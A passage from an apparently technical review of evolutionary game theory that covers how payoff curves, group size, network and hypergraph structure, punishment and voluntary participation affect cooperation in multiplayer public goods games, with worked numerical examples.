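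As v falls to zero, only the first contribution counts, and the game becomes the volunteer's dilemma. As v grows, most of the value comes from the last contribution, as in the stag hunt. Peña and colleagues show that the whole classification follows from their sign rule. Because the gains in this model either always rise or always fall, it can produce a critical mass or a stable mixture, but not both in the same game.

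Hauert and McAvoy study an even simpler curve. The multiplication factor itself changes in equal steps from r_1, when one member contributes, to r_n, when all do. The gain function is then a straight line for groups of any size, and the mixed equilibrium lies at

x* = (n − r_1) / (2(r_n − r_1)).

Suppose the multiplication factor in a group of eight rises steadily from 3 with one contributor to 7 with eight. When everyone contributes, each member earns 6 after contributing 1. If one member defects, the factor drops to 6.43 and the defector earns 5.63, which is less than they would earn by contributing. Full cooperation is therefore stable even though the factor never reaches 8, the value needed to make contributing worthwhile in a linear game. But cooperators spread only if they start with more than 62.5% of the population.

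Diminishing returns help less in this model. If the average of r_1 and r_n is below n, cooperators make up at most a quarter of the stable mixture. In a group of eight where the factor falls from 9 to 1, they make up 6%.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns*, let the multiplication factor depend in any way on the number of contributors. They found that in a finite population with rare mutations and weak selection, only the factor in fully cooperative groups determines whether cooperation or defection is more common in the long run. In large populations, cooperation is more common if this factor is greater than the group size, n. The other factors have no effect because, averaged over all population compositions, each number of cooperating companions is equally likely. When the gains from contributing are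 summed over these numbers, the outputs of partly cooperative groups cancel, leaving only the output of a fully cooperative group.

By this long-run measure, the group of eight whose factor rises from 3 to 7 would mostly defect, even though cooperation is stable there once it is common.

Group size and the payoff curve can also vary. *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games* (2026) analyses populations whose members play in pairs and in groups of three. For a single group size, it again finds a range of r in which cooperators and defectors coexist, as in the snowdrift game, as well as cases that resemble the stag hunt. In *Nonlinear Public Goods Game in Dynamical Environments* (2025), the balance between synergy and discounting depends on the environment, which changes with the players' behaviour. The population either settles into a stable mixture or oscillates,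 according to how sensitively and how fast the environment responds.

### Larger groups lower both equilibria

Peña and Nöldeke studied how these equilibria change with group size. They assumed that each player's payoff depends on the number of cooperators and not directly on group size, as when everyone in a group benefits from the same alarm call. They proved that adding members to the group moves every mixed equilibrium to a lower share of cooperators, provided that the number of equilibria stays the same.

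This has two opposite effects on cooperation. It lowers the stable mixture, so fewer players cooperate, but it also lowers the critical mass, so cooperation needs fewer players to start. A threshold game has both effects, as in Peña and Nöldeke's example of a group that needs three contributors, with b = 5 and c = 1.

| Group size n | Critical mass | Stable mixture | Chance of success at the mixture | Average payoff at the mixture |
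|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24% | 76% | 91% | 3.77 |
| 10 | 11% | 36% | 77% | 3.48 |
| 20 | 5.6% | 17% | 70% | 3.34 |
| 30 | 3.7% | 11% | 68% | 3.30 |

A group of thirty reaches three contributors with a much smaller share of cooperators than a group of five does, which lowers the critical mass. But each member of the larger group also has more others who might contribute, so contributing stops being worthwhile at a lower share of cooperators.

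This holds only if the number of contributors the task needs stays fixed as the group grows. If it rises in proportion to the group, as in the majority tasks above, cooperation eventually disappears. Cooperation can disappear even with a fixed threshold. In an example from Nöldeke and Peña (2020), *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, a task that needs six contributors at c/b = 0.2 sustains cooperation in groups of up to 22 but no larger. At the same c/b, tasks that need four or fewer contributors can sustain it in groups of any size.

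Peña and Nöldeke's result also changes when members divide the benefit. When a group needs three contributors and shares a total benefit of 20c, the critical mass falls from 31% to 29% as the group grows from four members to five. If the total is only 14c, it rises from 40% to 42%. In Hauert and McAvoy's model, where members also divide the output, a factor that rises from 3 to 7 gives a critical mass of 37.5% in groups of six and 87.5% in groups of ten. In groups of eleven or more, defectors take over whatever the starting mix.

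Real groups vary in size, and this variation can matter as much as the average size. Broom and colleagues found that more variation favours cooperation in public goods games without thresholds, but can either help or hinder it in games with thresholds.

### Is a stable mixture good for the group?

Olson's claim that larger groups serve their common interests less well has been difficult to prove in general. Nöldeke and Peña prove it for threshold games that need more than one contributor. At the stable mixture, both the chance of success and the average payoff fall with every additional member, as in the table above. Adding members brings in more potential contributors, but each becomes less likely to contribute, and the second effect is always larger.

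In large groups that need three contributors, when the cost-to-benefit ratio c/b is below about 0.10, the average number of contributors rises with group size while the chance of success falls. The extra contributions are made partly in groups that already have enough and partly in groups that still fail.

The decline has a limit. In the example with b = 5, c = 1 and three contributors needed, the chance of success stays above 64% and the average payoff above 3.2, however large the group. A very large group at the stable mixture therefore still earns about four fifths of the payoff from full cooperation, even though the share of cooperators is close to zero.

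These results assume that players are identical and can't agree on who will contribute. If they could agree, exactly m members would contribute and the group would always succeed with no wasted effort. Players who meet repeatedly might manage this by taking turns. Nöldeke and Peña's result also depends on everyone knowing the costs and benefits. In a model of the volunteer's dilemma that they cite, each player's cost and benefit are private, and the average payoff rises with group size. A plausible reason is that a larger group is more likely to include someone with a low cost of volunteering.

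### More than two strategies

The sign rule applies only when players choose between two strategies. With more strategies, the difference between pairs and groups grows. Pairs have at most one isolated equilibrium at which all strategies coexist, however many strategies there are. In *Evolutionary games in the multiverse*, Gokhale and Traulsen (2010) proved that the maximum for groups of n players with s strategies is (n − 1)^(s − 1). With three strategies, four players can have up to nine such equilibria and ten players up to 81.

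Most games have far fewer equilibria than the maximum possible. When Gokhale and Traulsen drew payoffs at random for games with four players and three strategies, only about 24% of the games had two or more equilibria at which all three strategies coexist. The chance of reaching the maximum fell as they added players or strategies.

The number of cells that interact at once may affect how strains of *Escherichia coli* coexist. One strain produces a toxin, a second resists it and a third is sensitive to it. The toxin kills the sensitive strain, the sensitive strain outgrows the resistant one because resistance slows growth, and the resistant strain outgrows the producer. Biologists usually model these strains as meeting in pairs, which allows at most one state in which all three coexist. If cells interact in larger groups, there may be several such states, and the one a population reaches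 would depend on its initial mix of strains.

In some groups, success depends on who does what as well as on how many cooperate. Lionesses in Namibia's Etosha National Park hunt in teams in which some drive the prey and others lie in ambush, and they succeed more often when each takes her preferred position. Theorists can average over the possible arrangements and use the gain function as before if groups form at random, but not if the same animals keep hunting together.

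### Measured payoff curves

The best-known measured case is baker's yeast feeding on sucrose. Yeast cells secrete an enzyme, invertase, that splits sucrose into simpler sugars, nearly all of which diffuse away to other cells. In 2009 Jeff Gore, Hyun Youk and Alexander van Oudenaarden mixed cells that make the enzyme with cells that do not. The two types converged on a stable mixture, whether the producers started out common or rare. The researchers also found that growth increases steeply with sugar when sugar is scarce and then levels off, so returns diminish.

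Unlike the players in the volunteer's dilemma, all the yeast cells in a well-mixed culture draw on a single pool, so the group is the entire population. Hauert and McAvoy show that cooperators always lose in this situation, whatever the payoff curve, because everyone receives the same benefit and only cooperators give something up to provide it. Yeast producers survive because they capture about 1% of the sugar before it diffuses away. When producers are rare and sugar is scarce, the benefit of that 1% outweighs the burden of making the enzyme. Diminishing returns therefore help yeast producers through their private share of the sugar, whereas they help volunteers through the chance of landing in a group with no other volunteer.

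Hauert and McAvoy also mention cancer cells, some of which secrete growth factors that neighbouring cells use. Growth follows an S-shaped curve as the concentration of these factors rises, so a critical mass and a stable mixture are possible but not guaranteed.

Evidence from animal groups is less direct. Individuals in larger groups are usually less vigilant, as the volunteer's dilemma predicts, and this is among the most often replicated findings in behavioural ecology. But a member of a larger group is also less likely to be the one a predator catches, which reduces the need for vigilance even if nobody relies on others' alarm calls. De Jaegher notes that no systematic study has established which kinds of game are common in nature.

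Settling this would take precise measurements, because a small difference in cost can decide whether cooperation survives. In the group of 15 that needs eight contributors, cooperation can last if contributing costs 20% of the benefit, but at 21% it dies out whatever the starting mix of cooperators and defectors.

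## Networks and overlapping groups

The results on payoff curves assume that groups form at random. But most individuals repeatedly meet the same few neighbours, and mainly copy or compete with them. Theorists who study networks therefore argue that who plays with whom matters more than group size. Their best-known evidence is a rule for pairs, only part of which applies to groups.

### The rule for pairs

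In 2006 Hisashi Ohtsuki and colleagues studied the prisoner's dilemma on a large network in which every player has k neighbours. A cooperator pays c for each neighbour, who receives b. From time to time a random player dies, and the neighbours compete to fill the empty place with a copy of themselves, with chances that rise with their payoffs. This process is called death-birth updating. When selection is weak, meaning that payoffs change these chances only slightly, it favours cooperation if

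b/c > k.

The rule follows from comparing a cooperator and a defector who compete for the same empty place. Because copies settle next to their originals, the cooperator has more cooperating neighbours than the defector, on average exactly one more under weak selection. The cooperator therefore receives b more in benefits but loses kc by helping its k neighbours, so selection favours cooperation only if b exceeds kc.

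The result depends on who competes with whom. Under birth-death updating, players with higher payoffs are more likely to reproduce, and each offspring replaces a random neighbour of its parent. Cooperators then compete with the neighbouring defectors they help. This help cancels the advantage of having an extra cooperating neighbour, so only the cost of cooperating remains. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016), in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs*, found that weak selection never favours cooperation under this rule if all players have the same number of neighbours, whatever the arrangement of cooperators and defectors. The same cancellation occurs under pairwise comparison, in which a player considers one random neighbour and is more likely to copy that neighbour if the neighbour's payoff is higher.

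### From neighbours to neighbours' neighbours

Ohtsuki's method tracks how often neighbours share a strategy, and *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* (2024) extends it to group games with any number of strategies. But a network of pairwise links does not specify who belongs to a group, and theorists have defined groups in two ways.

In *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs* (Peña, Wu and colleagues, 2016), each player earns its payoff from a single game with its k neighbours, so the group size is n = k + 1. A linear game amounts to a set of pair games, and the rule for pair games still applies. In the linear public goods game, a contributor gives rc/n to each neighbour at a net cost of c(1 − r/n), so contributing spreads under death-birth updating if r > n/2.

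In the more common set-up, each player organises a game with its neighbours and also joins the games that its neighbours organise, contributing c to each. On a square lattice with four neighbours, a player takes part in five games of five. It plays with 12 others, eight of whom are neighbours of its neighbours. Under death-birth updating, it also competes with those eight for empty places. A contributor here helps its rivals directly, so contributing has to be more productive to spread.

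Wang and Su (2026), in *Public goods games on any population structure*, derived the r at which weak selection favours cooperation on any network with these overlapping games. In a very large network in which every position looks alike and no two neighbours of a player are neighbours of each other, their condition simplifies to

r > n²/(n + 2)

under death-birth updating, and to r > n under pairwise comparison. The table compares these thresholds with the one for a single game per player.

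| Group size n | r required under pairwise comparison | r required under death-birth updating, one game per player | r required under death-birth updating, overlapping games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 9 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 98 |

The pairwise-comparison column also gives the threshold for random groups in a large population, so by this measure the network does not help cooperation under pairwise comparison. Under death-birth updating with overlapping games, the network helps small groups noticeably, but it always lowers the required r by less than 2. The return per contribution, r/n, still has to exceed 0.6 in groups of three and 0.98 in groups of a hundred.

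Triangles, in which two neighbours of a player are also neighbours of each other, reduce the threshold under death-birth updating. On a square lattice where diagonal cells also count as neighbours, groups have nine members and the threshold is 5.8 instead of 7.4. Wang and Su found the same effect on networks that start as a ring with many triangles and lose them as links are rewired at random. Triangles made little difference under pairwise comparison.

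Attila Szolnoki, Matjaž Perc and others have simulated the lattice with four neighbours under pairwise comparison and much stronger selection. Cooperators survived once r reached about 3.7, well below the table's value of 5. They formed compact clusters, in which most of a contributor's co-players also contributed, and selection was strong enough to maintain the clusters. The value of 5 is therefore a weak-selection result, not a general limit for lattices.

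### Hubs

In most real networks, a few individuals, called hubs, have far more neighbours than the rest. In 2008 Francisco Santos, Marta Santos and Jorge Pacheco simulated overlapping public goods games on such networks and found that the networks promoted cooperation, especially when each cooperator split one fixed contribution among all its games. A cooperating hub then puts little into each game but receives a share of the returns from many. A defecting hub can also earn a lot at first, but its earnings fall as its neighbours copy it and stop contributing, while a cooperating hub earns more as its neighbours copy it.

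The set-up can influence such results. Peña and Rochat (2012), in *Bipartite Graphs as Models of Population Structures in Evolutionary Multiplayer Games*, point out that it links the number of games a player joins to the size of those games and makes the groups overlap heavily. They recommend representing players and groups separately, so that each feature can vary independently.

Wang and Su's theory averages a player's payoffs over its games, which removes the advantage of playing more often. On networks where newcomers connect mostly to well-connected players, making the network slightly more uneven lowered the required r, but further unevenness raised it. When they added up payoffs instead, the required r on the real networks they studied was usually a little lower.

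Their most striking example is the star, in which a single hub connects many players who have no other neighbour. Cooperation cannot gain ground on a star in pair games, but in large public goods games on a star it does once r exceeds 4, under all three updating rules they studied. However, contributing is then in each player's own interest, so there is no dilemma. Each outer player contributes c to each of two games, its own with the hub and the hub's large game. It gets back rc/2 from the first and almost nothing from the second, which exceeds its total contribution of 2c when r is greater than 4. The hub benefits from contributing at an even lower r.

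Several stars with connected hubs provide better evidence that structure matters. When there are many hubs, each with many outer players, the threshold falls to 2 under pairwise comparison and to 4/3 under death-birth updating. Even then, an outer player gets back less than it contributes. Cooperation can spread because a hub surrounded by cooperators earns more than a hub surrounded by defectors. The poorer hub tends to copy the richer one, and its neighbours then copy it.

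Wang and Su also calculated the thresholds for all 12,111 networks of three to eight players. About 99% of them favour cooperation at some r of 30 or less, whichever of the three updating rules applies. In pair games, no network favours cooperation under two of the rules, and slightly more than half fail to under death-birth updating. But 30 is a generous limit, because in groups of at most eight, contributors get back more than they put in once r exceeds 8. The fully connected network never supports cooperation, even if r exceeds the population size, because all its members share a single pool.

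On four real networks, which link tribes in New Guinea, Australian schoolchildren, species in the Florida Everglades and barn swallows, the threshold for r was higher than the average group size. For the 16 allied and rival New Guinea tribes, who have 7.25 neighbours on average, it was between about 13 and 17, depending on the updating rule and how payoffs add up. Wang and Su conclude that networks alone cannot fully explain cooperation in such populations.

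### Nonlinear games, where structure can do harm

When payoffs are nonlinear, a group game is no longer equivalent to a set of pair games, even if each player takes part in only one group game. Peña and colleagues studied this case under death-birth updating and weak selection. They counted cooperation as favoured if a single cooperator is more likely to take over a population of defectors than a single defector is to take over a population of cooperators.

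The simplest network is a large ring, on which each player plays with its two neighbours. Cooperation is then favoured if

a_1 + a_2 > b_0 + b_1.

When strategies form blocks on the ring, a change can happen only at the border between two blocks. If the last cooperator in a block dies, its two neighbors compete to replace it. The neighboring cooperator has two cooperating companions, counting the one that died, and earns a_2, while the neighboring defector has one and earns b_1. If the first defector in the next block dies instead, the competing cooperator earns a_1 and the competing defector earns b_0. The payoffs a_0 and b_2 do not matter, because nobody on the ring ever has two companions of the opposite type.

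In the volunteer's dilemma, cooperation on a ring requires b/c above 2, compared with 3 in random groups of three. The advantage is smaller on networks with more neighbours, where the threshold is 3.2 instead of 4 in groups of four and about 8.8 instead of 9 in groups of nine.

These estimates assume that the network has few short loops. In simulations with 100 players, they were accurate for random networks but overestimated how well cooperation would do on lattices and on rings with four or more neighbours. With six or more neighbours on a ring or lattice, cooperation needed a higher b/c than in random groups. In linear games under the same updating rule and weak selection, network structure never hindered cooperation in this way.

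This is most likely because volunteers are most useful where there are no others, while local copying places them next to each other. Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli reported in 2004 that spatial structure often reduces cooperation in the two-player snowdrift game, where the best reply is also to do the opposite of one's partner.

Mikkelsen and Bach (2016), in *Threshold games and cooperation on multiplayer graphs*, obtained a similar result without weak selection. They simulated 300 players in threshold games, most of which needed two contributors. Each player adjusted its probability of cooperating according to how well the cooperators and defectors it met were doing. Cooperation collapsed at a lower cost when connections were more local. As the cost rose, it lasted longest in fully mixed populations and on random networks, and collapsed earliest on rings with only short connections.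 Players in tightly clustered neighbourhoods behaved as if they lived in a much smaller, fully mixed population, and small populations lose cooperation earlier because chance is more likely to move them below the critical mass.

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Group Cooperation on Heterogeneous Higher-Order Networks* (2025) finds that uneven group sizes lower the threshold in multiplayer snowdrift games but have almost no effect in public goods games.

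### Communities

In *The rules of multiplayer cooperation in networks of communities*, Pires and Broom (2024) model a population divided into many communities of n members. Individuals nearly always stay in their own community, where all members play one game together, and rarely meet members of another. The model covers ten games and six updating rules. Two of the rules, including death-birth updating, are "local". They pick the first individual at random, and payoffs affect only the second pick, which is made among those in contact with the first.

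The table gives the ratio above which weak selection favours cooperation when there are many communities.

| Game | Ratio | Local rules, communities of 5 and 10 | The four other rules, communities of 5 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear public goods game | r | 2.5 and 5 | 5 and 10 |
| Volunteer's dilemma, or a task that needs several contributors | b/c | 2.5 and 5 | 5 and 10 |
| Snowdrift game with shared cost | b/c | 0.98 and 1.4 | 2.3 and 2.9 |
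| Charitable game, in which contributions go only to the other members | total benefit per contribution / c | 4 and 9 | never |

The required ratio rises with community size because larger communities give defectors an advantage at more stages of a takeover, while the gain from full cooperation stays the same. In the linear game, each member of a fully cooperative community earns (r − 1)c, while members of a defecting community earn nothing, so cooperators do better when communities compete. But before a strategy can take over a community, it has to pass through every mixed stage, from one cooperator to n − 1. At each stage a defector earns c more than a cooperator, and under weak selection these disadvantages add up to (n − 1)c. Cooperation therefore wins if r > n. The local rules strengthen competition between communities and weaken it within them, which halves the threshold.

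Under the four other rules, r must again exceed n, so contributors get back more than they put in. The charitable game removes this private return by giving contributors nothing back from their own contribution, which isolates the effect of community structure. Cooperation then never evolves under those four rules. Under the local rules it requires a ratio above n − 1, which is the rule for pairs applied to a player with n − 1 neighbours.

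Cooperation is harder with fewer communities. With only two communities of five, the charitable game requires a ratio of 16 instead of 4. The way the communities are connected makes no difference as long as visits are rare enough. In this model, size matters but the pattern of connections does not, which is nearly the reverse of the networks position.

The multiplayer hawk-dove game, where the resource already exists, is an exception. Cooperators share the resource peacefully, while defectors try to take all of it and incur a cost K when they lose a fight. Cooperation needs a low ratio of the resource's value V to K, and this condition is generally easier to meet in larger communities. Under the four other rules, V/K has to be below 1.3 in communities of five and below 2.5 in communities of ten. A defector in a large community faces many costly fights, so cooperators can do better even within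 their own community.

### Links that join whole groups

An ordinary network represents three friends who meet in pairs the same way as three friends who meet as a trio. A hypergraph can represent the difference because each of its links, called hyperlinks, can join any number of players.

The rule for pairs extends neatly to a very large hypergraph in which every player belongs to k groups of n members and shares no more than one group with anybody else. A contributor gives rc/n to each fellow member and pays a net cost of c(1 − r/n) in each of the k groups. Under death-birth updating and weak selection, the help to one fellow member must again exceed the total cost, so contributing spreads if

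r/n > k/(k + 1).

The return per contribution, r/n, has to exceed 0.5 for players in one group, 0.67 for players in two and 0.83 for players in five. Group size matters only through r/n, but if r stays fixed, larger groups make the condition harder to meet. The dependence on r/n alone is the clearest support for the networks position, though the result is for one updating rule. *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks*, by Sheng, McAvoy and colleagues, provides a general method for hypergraphs of this kind, including cases in which players also copy strategies through their groups.

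In an earlier theory, published in 2024, Anzhi Sheng and co-authors studied uneven networks that combine pairs with larger groups. They found that group interactions can promote cooperation on a broad range of networks, particularly where several communities are joined. *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games* notes that this result, too, assumes weak selection and death-birth updating.

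Other updating rules are less favourable to cooperation. In *Evolutionary dynamics of higher-order interactions in social networks*, Alvarez-Rodriguez, Battiston and colleagues (2020) simulated linear public goods games among 1,000 players in groups of two to five. In each step, a random player compared its average payoff with that of the highest earner in one of its groups. The larger the gap, the more likely the player was to copy that member. When the hypergraph had many hyperlinks, cooperation won only if r/n exceeded 1, as in a well-mixed population.

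When there were just enough hyperlinks to connect everybody, cooperation appeared at a lower r/n, and at a still lower r/n in larger groups. Sparse hypergraphs contain partly isolated regions where groups of cooperators are safe from defectors. Connecting 1,000 players takes a smaller fraction of all possible groups of five than of all possible pairs, so the sparsest hypergraphs with groups of five are further from complete mixing than the sparsest ones with pairs. Part of the benefit of larger groups here therefore comes from comparing hypergraphs of different density.

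Hubs removed this advantage by connecting the isolated regions, and the threshold moved back towards 1. Santos and colleagues found the opposite on ordinary networks. The results may differ partly because Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues averaged payoffs over games and had cooperators contribute in full to every group. By contrast, Burgio, Matamalas and colleagues (2020), in *Evolution of Cooperation in the Presence of Higher-Order Interactions*, expect cooperators on uneven hypergraphs to support each other more as groups grow.

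In Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues' model, whether cooperation spreads among players in groups of different sizes depends on the average return over their groups. Suppose half of a player's groups are pairs in which a contribution returns 0.5, and half are groups of five in which it returns 1.6. The average is 1.05, so cooperation spreads even to the pairs, where contributors get back less than they put in. Players in this model use the same strategy in all their groups. *Drivers of cooperation in social dilemmas on higher-order networks* (2025) lets players behave differently in pairs and trios, and finds that cooperation benefits when the pairs lie inside the trios.

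### Sudden jumps to cooperation

Civilini, Sadekar and colleagues (2023) report a more dramatic effect of group interactions in *Explosive cooperation in social dilemmas on higher-order networks*. They simulated 1,000 players in both two-player and three-player games. In each game, the payoff was 1 for full cooperation, 0 for full defection, 1.5 for a lone defector and −0.5 for a lone cooperator. Players copied randomly chosen neighbours with a probability that rose with the payoff difference.

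Defection always took over when all games were between pairs. In the main example, cooperation became possible once three-player games made up a third of all games, and the stable share of cooperators jumped from zero to about half. When half the games had three players, about 79% of the population cooperated, but only if more than 21% cooperated at the start.

The jump comes more from the payoffs than from the network. In the main example, which uses groups of three, switching from defecting to cooperating changes a player's payoff by −0.5, 2.5 or −0.5 when zero, one or two companions cooperate. This negative, positive, negative pattern produces a critical mass and a stable mixture in random groups. A formula for a well-mixed population closely predicts the simulated results.

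A gain of 2.5 also conflicts with the three conditions for a social dilemma, because it makes cooperators earn more than defectors in at least one kind of mixed trio. With these payoffs, the largest gain that satisfies all three conditions is 1. At that gain, by the same formula, cooperation can persist only if at least two thirds of the games have three players.

### Copying from groups

In most of these models, payoffs come from group interactions, but players copy one individual at a time. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of cooperation promoted by higher-order strategy updates*, study four ways in which copying can also take place through groups. A player who copies the highest earner in a mixed group will usually copy a defector, whereas a player who first picks a successful group and then copies a random member is more likely to copy a cooperator.

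Lin, Zhou and Fang (2026) write in *Structure-aware imitation dynamics on higher-order networks* that researchers still poorly understand how such imitation rules interact with group structure. Even in a single group game, the required r differs by a factor of two between death-birth updating and pairwise comparison. Choosing between these rules would require evidence about how real populations copy.

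## Punishment, opting out and reputation

Clusters of contributors form only where people keep meeting the same neighbours, but in many large groups people act alongside strangers, as when they vote, pay taxes or go to war. Several theorists, including some who had found that reciprocity fails in large groups, argue that such groups need a response to defection other than withholding one's own contribution. They have mostly studied punishing defectors, staying out of the game, and refusing to help defectors in other dealings.

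### A penalty that falls on the defector alone

Suppose nine members of a group of ten contribute to a linear public goods game with r = 3 and c = 1. If one of them stops contributing in protest at the tenth member's defection, the defector loses 0.3, but the other eight contributors lose 2.4 between them. A fine reduces the defector's payoff without reducing theirs. It lets a group member respond to the defector alone, as each partner in a pair can already do by withholding cooperation.

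Fines also add up. In many models every punisher fines every defector in the group, so a defector may pay up to n − 1 fines. Let β be the size of a fine and γ the cost of imposing it. Sigmund, Hauert and colleagues (2010), in *Social Control and the Social Contract*, analyse a public goods game in which each contribution goes only to the other members, so that a defector always saves the full c. In a large population of contributors, defection does not pay if the share who punish exceeds

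c / ((n − 1)β).

With c = 1 and β = 0.7, the required share of punishers is 36% in groups of five, 16% in groups of ten and 1.4% in groups of a hundred. This share therefore falls as groups grow, while the required share of strict reciprocators rises. But a lone punisher among defectors loses γ(n − 1), which for γ = 0.7 is 2.8 in a group of five and 69 in a group of a hundred.

Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, found two ways in which punishment can support cooperation in repeated games. In one, a single punisher is enough, because it gains more from the others' contributions than it loses by punishing them. Suppose r = 3, c = 1, the game lasts 25 rounds and each act of punishment costs 1.5. If everyone contributes after being punished once, a lone punisher has a net gain in groups of up to 32. A second punisher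 in the same group bears the same costs but brings in no extra contributions, much like a second volunteer in the volunteer's dilemma. Henrich and Boyd write that punishment of this kind can increase at first but "cannot exceed a modest frequency".

The other way relies on what Boyd and Richerson called moralistic strategies. A moralist contributes, punishes defectors, and also punishes anyone who fails to punish them. When nearly everyone is a moralist, players do worse if they defect or leave the punishment to others. This stability doesn't depend on what the moralists demand. In a group of ten where each of the other nine members imposes a fine of 0.7, one lapse lowers a player's payoff by 6.3, so moralists can enforce any behaviour that lowers it by less than that, even one that harms the group.

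### Contributors who leave the punishing to others

Punishment is itself a public good because it keeps defectors away, which benefits everyone. Second-order free riders contribute but do not punish. They earn as much as punishers when nobody defects, and more whenever somebody does. Punishing them too only moves the problem up a level, because someone must then punish those who do not punish second-order free riders.

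The problem is smaller than it looks because punishers lose less when fewer people defect. Suppose contributing lowers a member's payoff by 0.2 per round, and punishing everyone else in the group would also lower it by 0.2. If only 2% of members defect, by mistake, punishing them lowers a punisher's payoff by 0.004 per round, a fiftieth of the loss from contributing. Punishers therefore fall behind non-punishing contributors by less as defection becomes rarer, whereas without punishment, contributors fall behind defectors by the same amount however rare defectors are.

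Boyd and Richerson, with the economists Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles, built a model on this asymmetry in *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (2003). They simulated many groups whose members tended to copy people with higher payoffs, mostly within their own group. Pairs of groups occasionally came into conflict. The group with fewer defectors was more likely to win, and the winners' strategies then replaced the losers'. Without punishment, defectors spread so quickly inside each group that conflict could preserve cooperation only in groups of a handful of members. Where punishers were common, they had only a slight disadvantage within their group, so differences between groups lasted long enough for occasional conflicts to preserve cooperation. Cooperation then survived in groups of dozens of members, and in groups of a hundred or more if conflicts were frequent enough.

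The model also suggests that real norms might be useful, even though punishment can stabilise useless ones, because groups with harmful norms would tend to lose to other groups. This explanation requires groups that differ and compete, but some researchers doubt that punishment itself requires them. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, argue that even modest punishment can bring about a lot of cooperation without such competition.

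Henrich and Boyd's own solution relies on how people learn. People copy successful behaviour, but they also have some tendency to copy whatever is common. If that tendency had to sustain contributions without punishment, it would need more than half the weight in people's learning, and new practices could then never spread. Sustaining punishment takes far less, because punishers have so little to lose. The weight has to exceed roughly

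error rate × cost of punishing / cost of being punished.

If 5% of intended contributions fail and punishing costs half as much as being punished, a 2.5% weight on conformity is enough to stabilise punishment. This threshold does not depend on group size. An even weaker tendency to conform can stabilise the punishment of non-punishers, because occasions for it are rarer. Fines at that level then make it advantageous to punish at the level below, and so on down to contribution.

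### Punishing only with enough others

In these models, a punisher acts whether or not anyone else does. In *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010) call this unrealistic. In the ethnographic accounts they cite, people gossip first and punish only when most of the group regards punishment as legitimate.

Punishers in the model begin by sending a costly signal that they are willing to punish. They then contribute and punish only if at least a set number of others have also signalled, and otherwise they defect. Non-punishers start by defecting, but contribute once they have been punished. The model also assumes that the total cost of punishing a target falls as more members join in. In the main example, each of m punishers bears a cost of k/m², where k is the cost of punishing alone, so their combined cost is k/m.

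The main example has groups of 18, 25 rounds on average, k = 1.5c, and a 10% chance in each round that a member defects despite the threat of punishment. A lone punisher would face about 1.7 defectors a round and lose about 2.6c by punishing them. With r = 2, each member gains only about 0.9c a round from cooperation, so a lone punisher would lose more than it gained. When four members punish together, each loses about 0.16c a round by punishing.

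Boyd, Gintis and Bowles's punishers do better than non-punishers only when they are pivotal, in groups that have exactly enough of them. As in threshold tasks, this produces a critical mass of punishers and, above it, a stable mixture of punishers and non-punishers. For r = 2, punishers cannot persist at all unless they require at least three others. When they do require three, groups get about two thirds of the gains that higher thresholds would bring. (Slight relatedness within groups can remove the critical mass, if r is high enough and the threshold low.)

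Second-order free riders do not destroy this arrangement. A player who contributes whenever enough others signal, but never punishes, avoids the first round's punishment and so does better than an ordinary non-punisher. Such players replace the non-punishers and leave the share of punishers about the same. If punishers became rarer, more groups would have exactly the number of punishers needed, and punishers would gain. Signaling must lower a player's payoff enough to deter players who would signal without punishing. The arrangement also depends on punishers' combined payoff loss falling as more of them take part. Otherwise, punishers would need to be much more common before selection kept them.

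### The option to stay out

Punishment requires that people can identify defectors. In *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games*, Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2002) studied optional participation, which works even when nobody can identify them. In each round, n randomly sampled players can join a public goods game. Abstainers decline and receive a safe income σ. The others contribute or defect, and share the pot. If only one player is willing to join, that player also receives σ. The safe income is more than each player earns if everyone defects and less than each earns if everyone cooperates, so 0 < σ < (r − 1)c.

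The number of participants, S, now varies. A contributor gets back rc/S from its own contribution, which is more than c when S is smaller than r. With samples of five, r = 3, c = 1 and σ = 1, the population goes through a cycle.

| State of the population | Cooperator earns | Defector earns | Abstainer earns | Type that spreads most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly everyone cooperates | 2.00 | 2.40 | 1 | Defectors |
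| 10% cooperate and 90% defect | −0.16 | 0.24 | 1 | Abstainers |
| 80% abstain, and the rest are half cooperators, half defectors | 1.10 | 0.90 | 1 | Cooperators |

In the third state, about 78% of the games that take place have only two participants, and in those a contribution of 1 returns 1.5 to the contributor. As cooperators spread, fewer people abstain and groups grow. Once fewer than about 46% of people abstain, defectors again earn more than cooperators.

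Defectors earn 1 more than cooperators in every group, even when they earn less on average across groups. Hauert and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of ten and r = 5. In the first, eight cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 4 each. In the second, two cooperators earn 0 each and eight defectors earn 1 each. Over both groups, cooperators average 2.4 and defectors 1.6, because most cooperators are in the first group, where payoffs are higher. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

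The cycle persists under replicator dynamics only if r is greater than 2. The smallest game has two participants, so at a lower r contributors always get back less from their own contribution than they put in. The population then abstains nearly all the time, with brief bursts of cooperation.

The condition r > 2 applies to samples of any size, but the groups that actually play remain small. At the balance point around which the cycle turns, 46% of the population abstains when five players are offered the game, 76% when ten are and 98% when a hundred are. The average number of willing players is 2.7, 2.4 and 2.2 respectively. Cooperation survives in a sample of a hundred because nearly everyone abstains.

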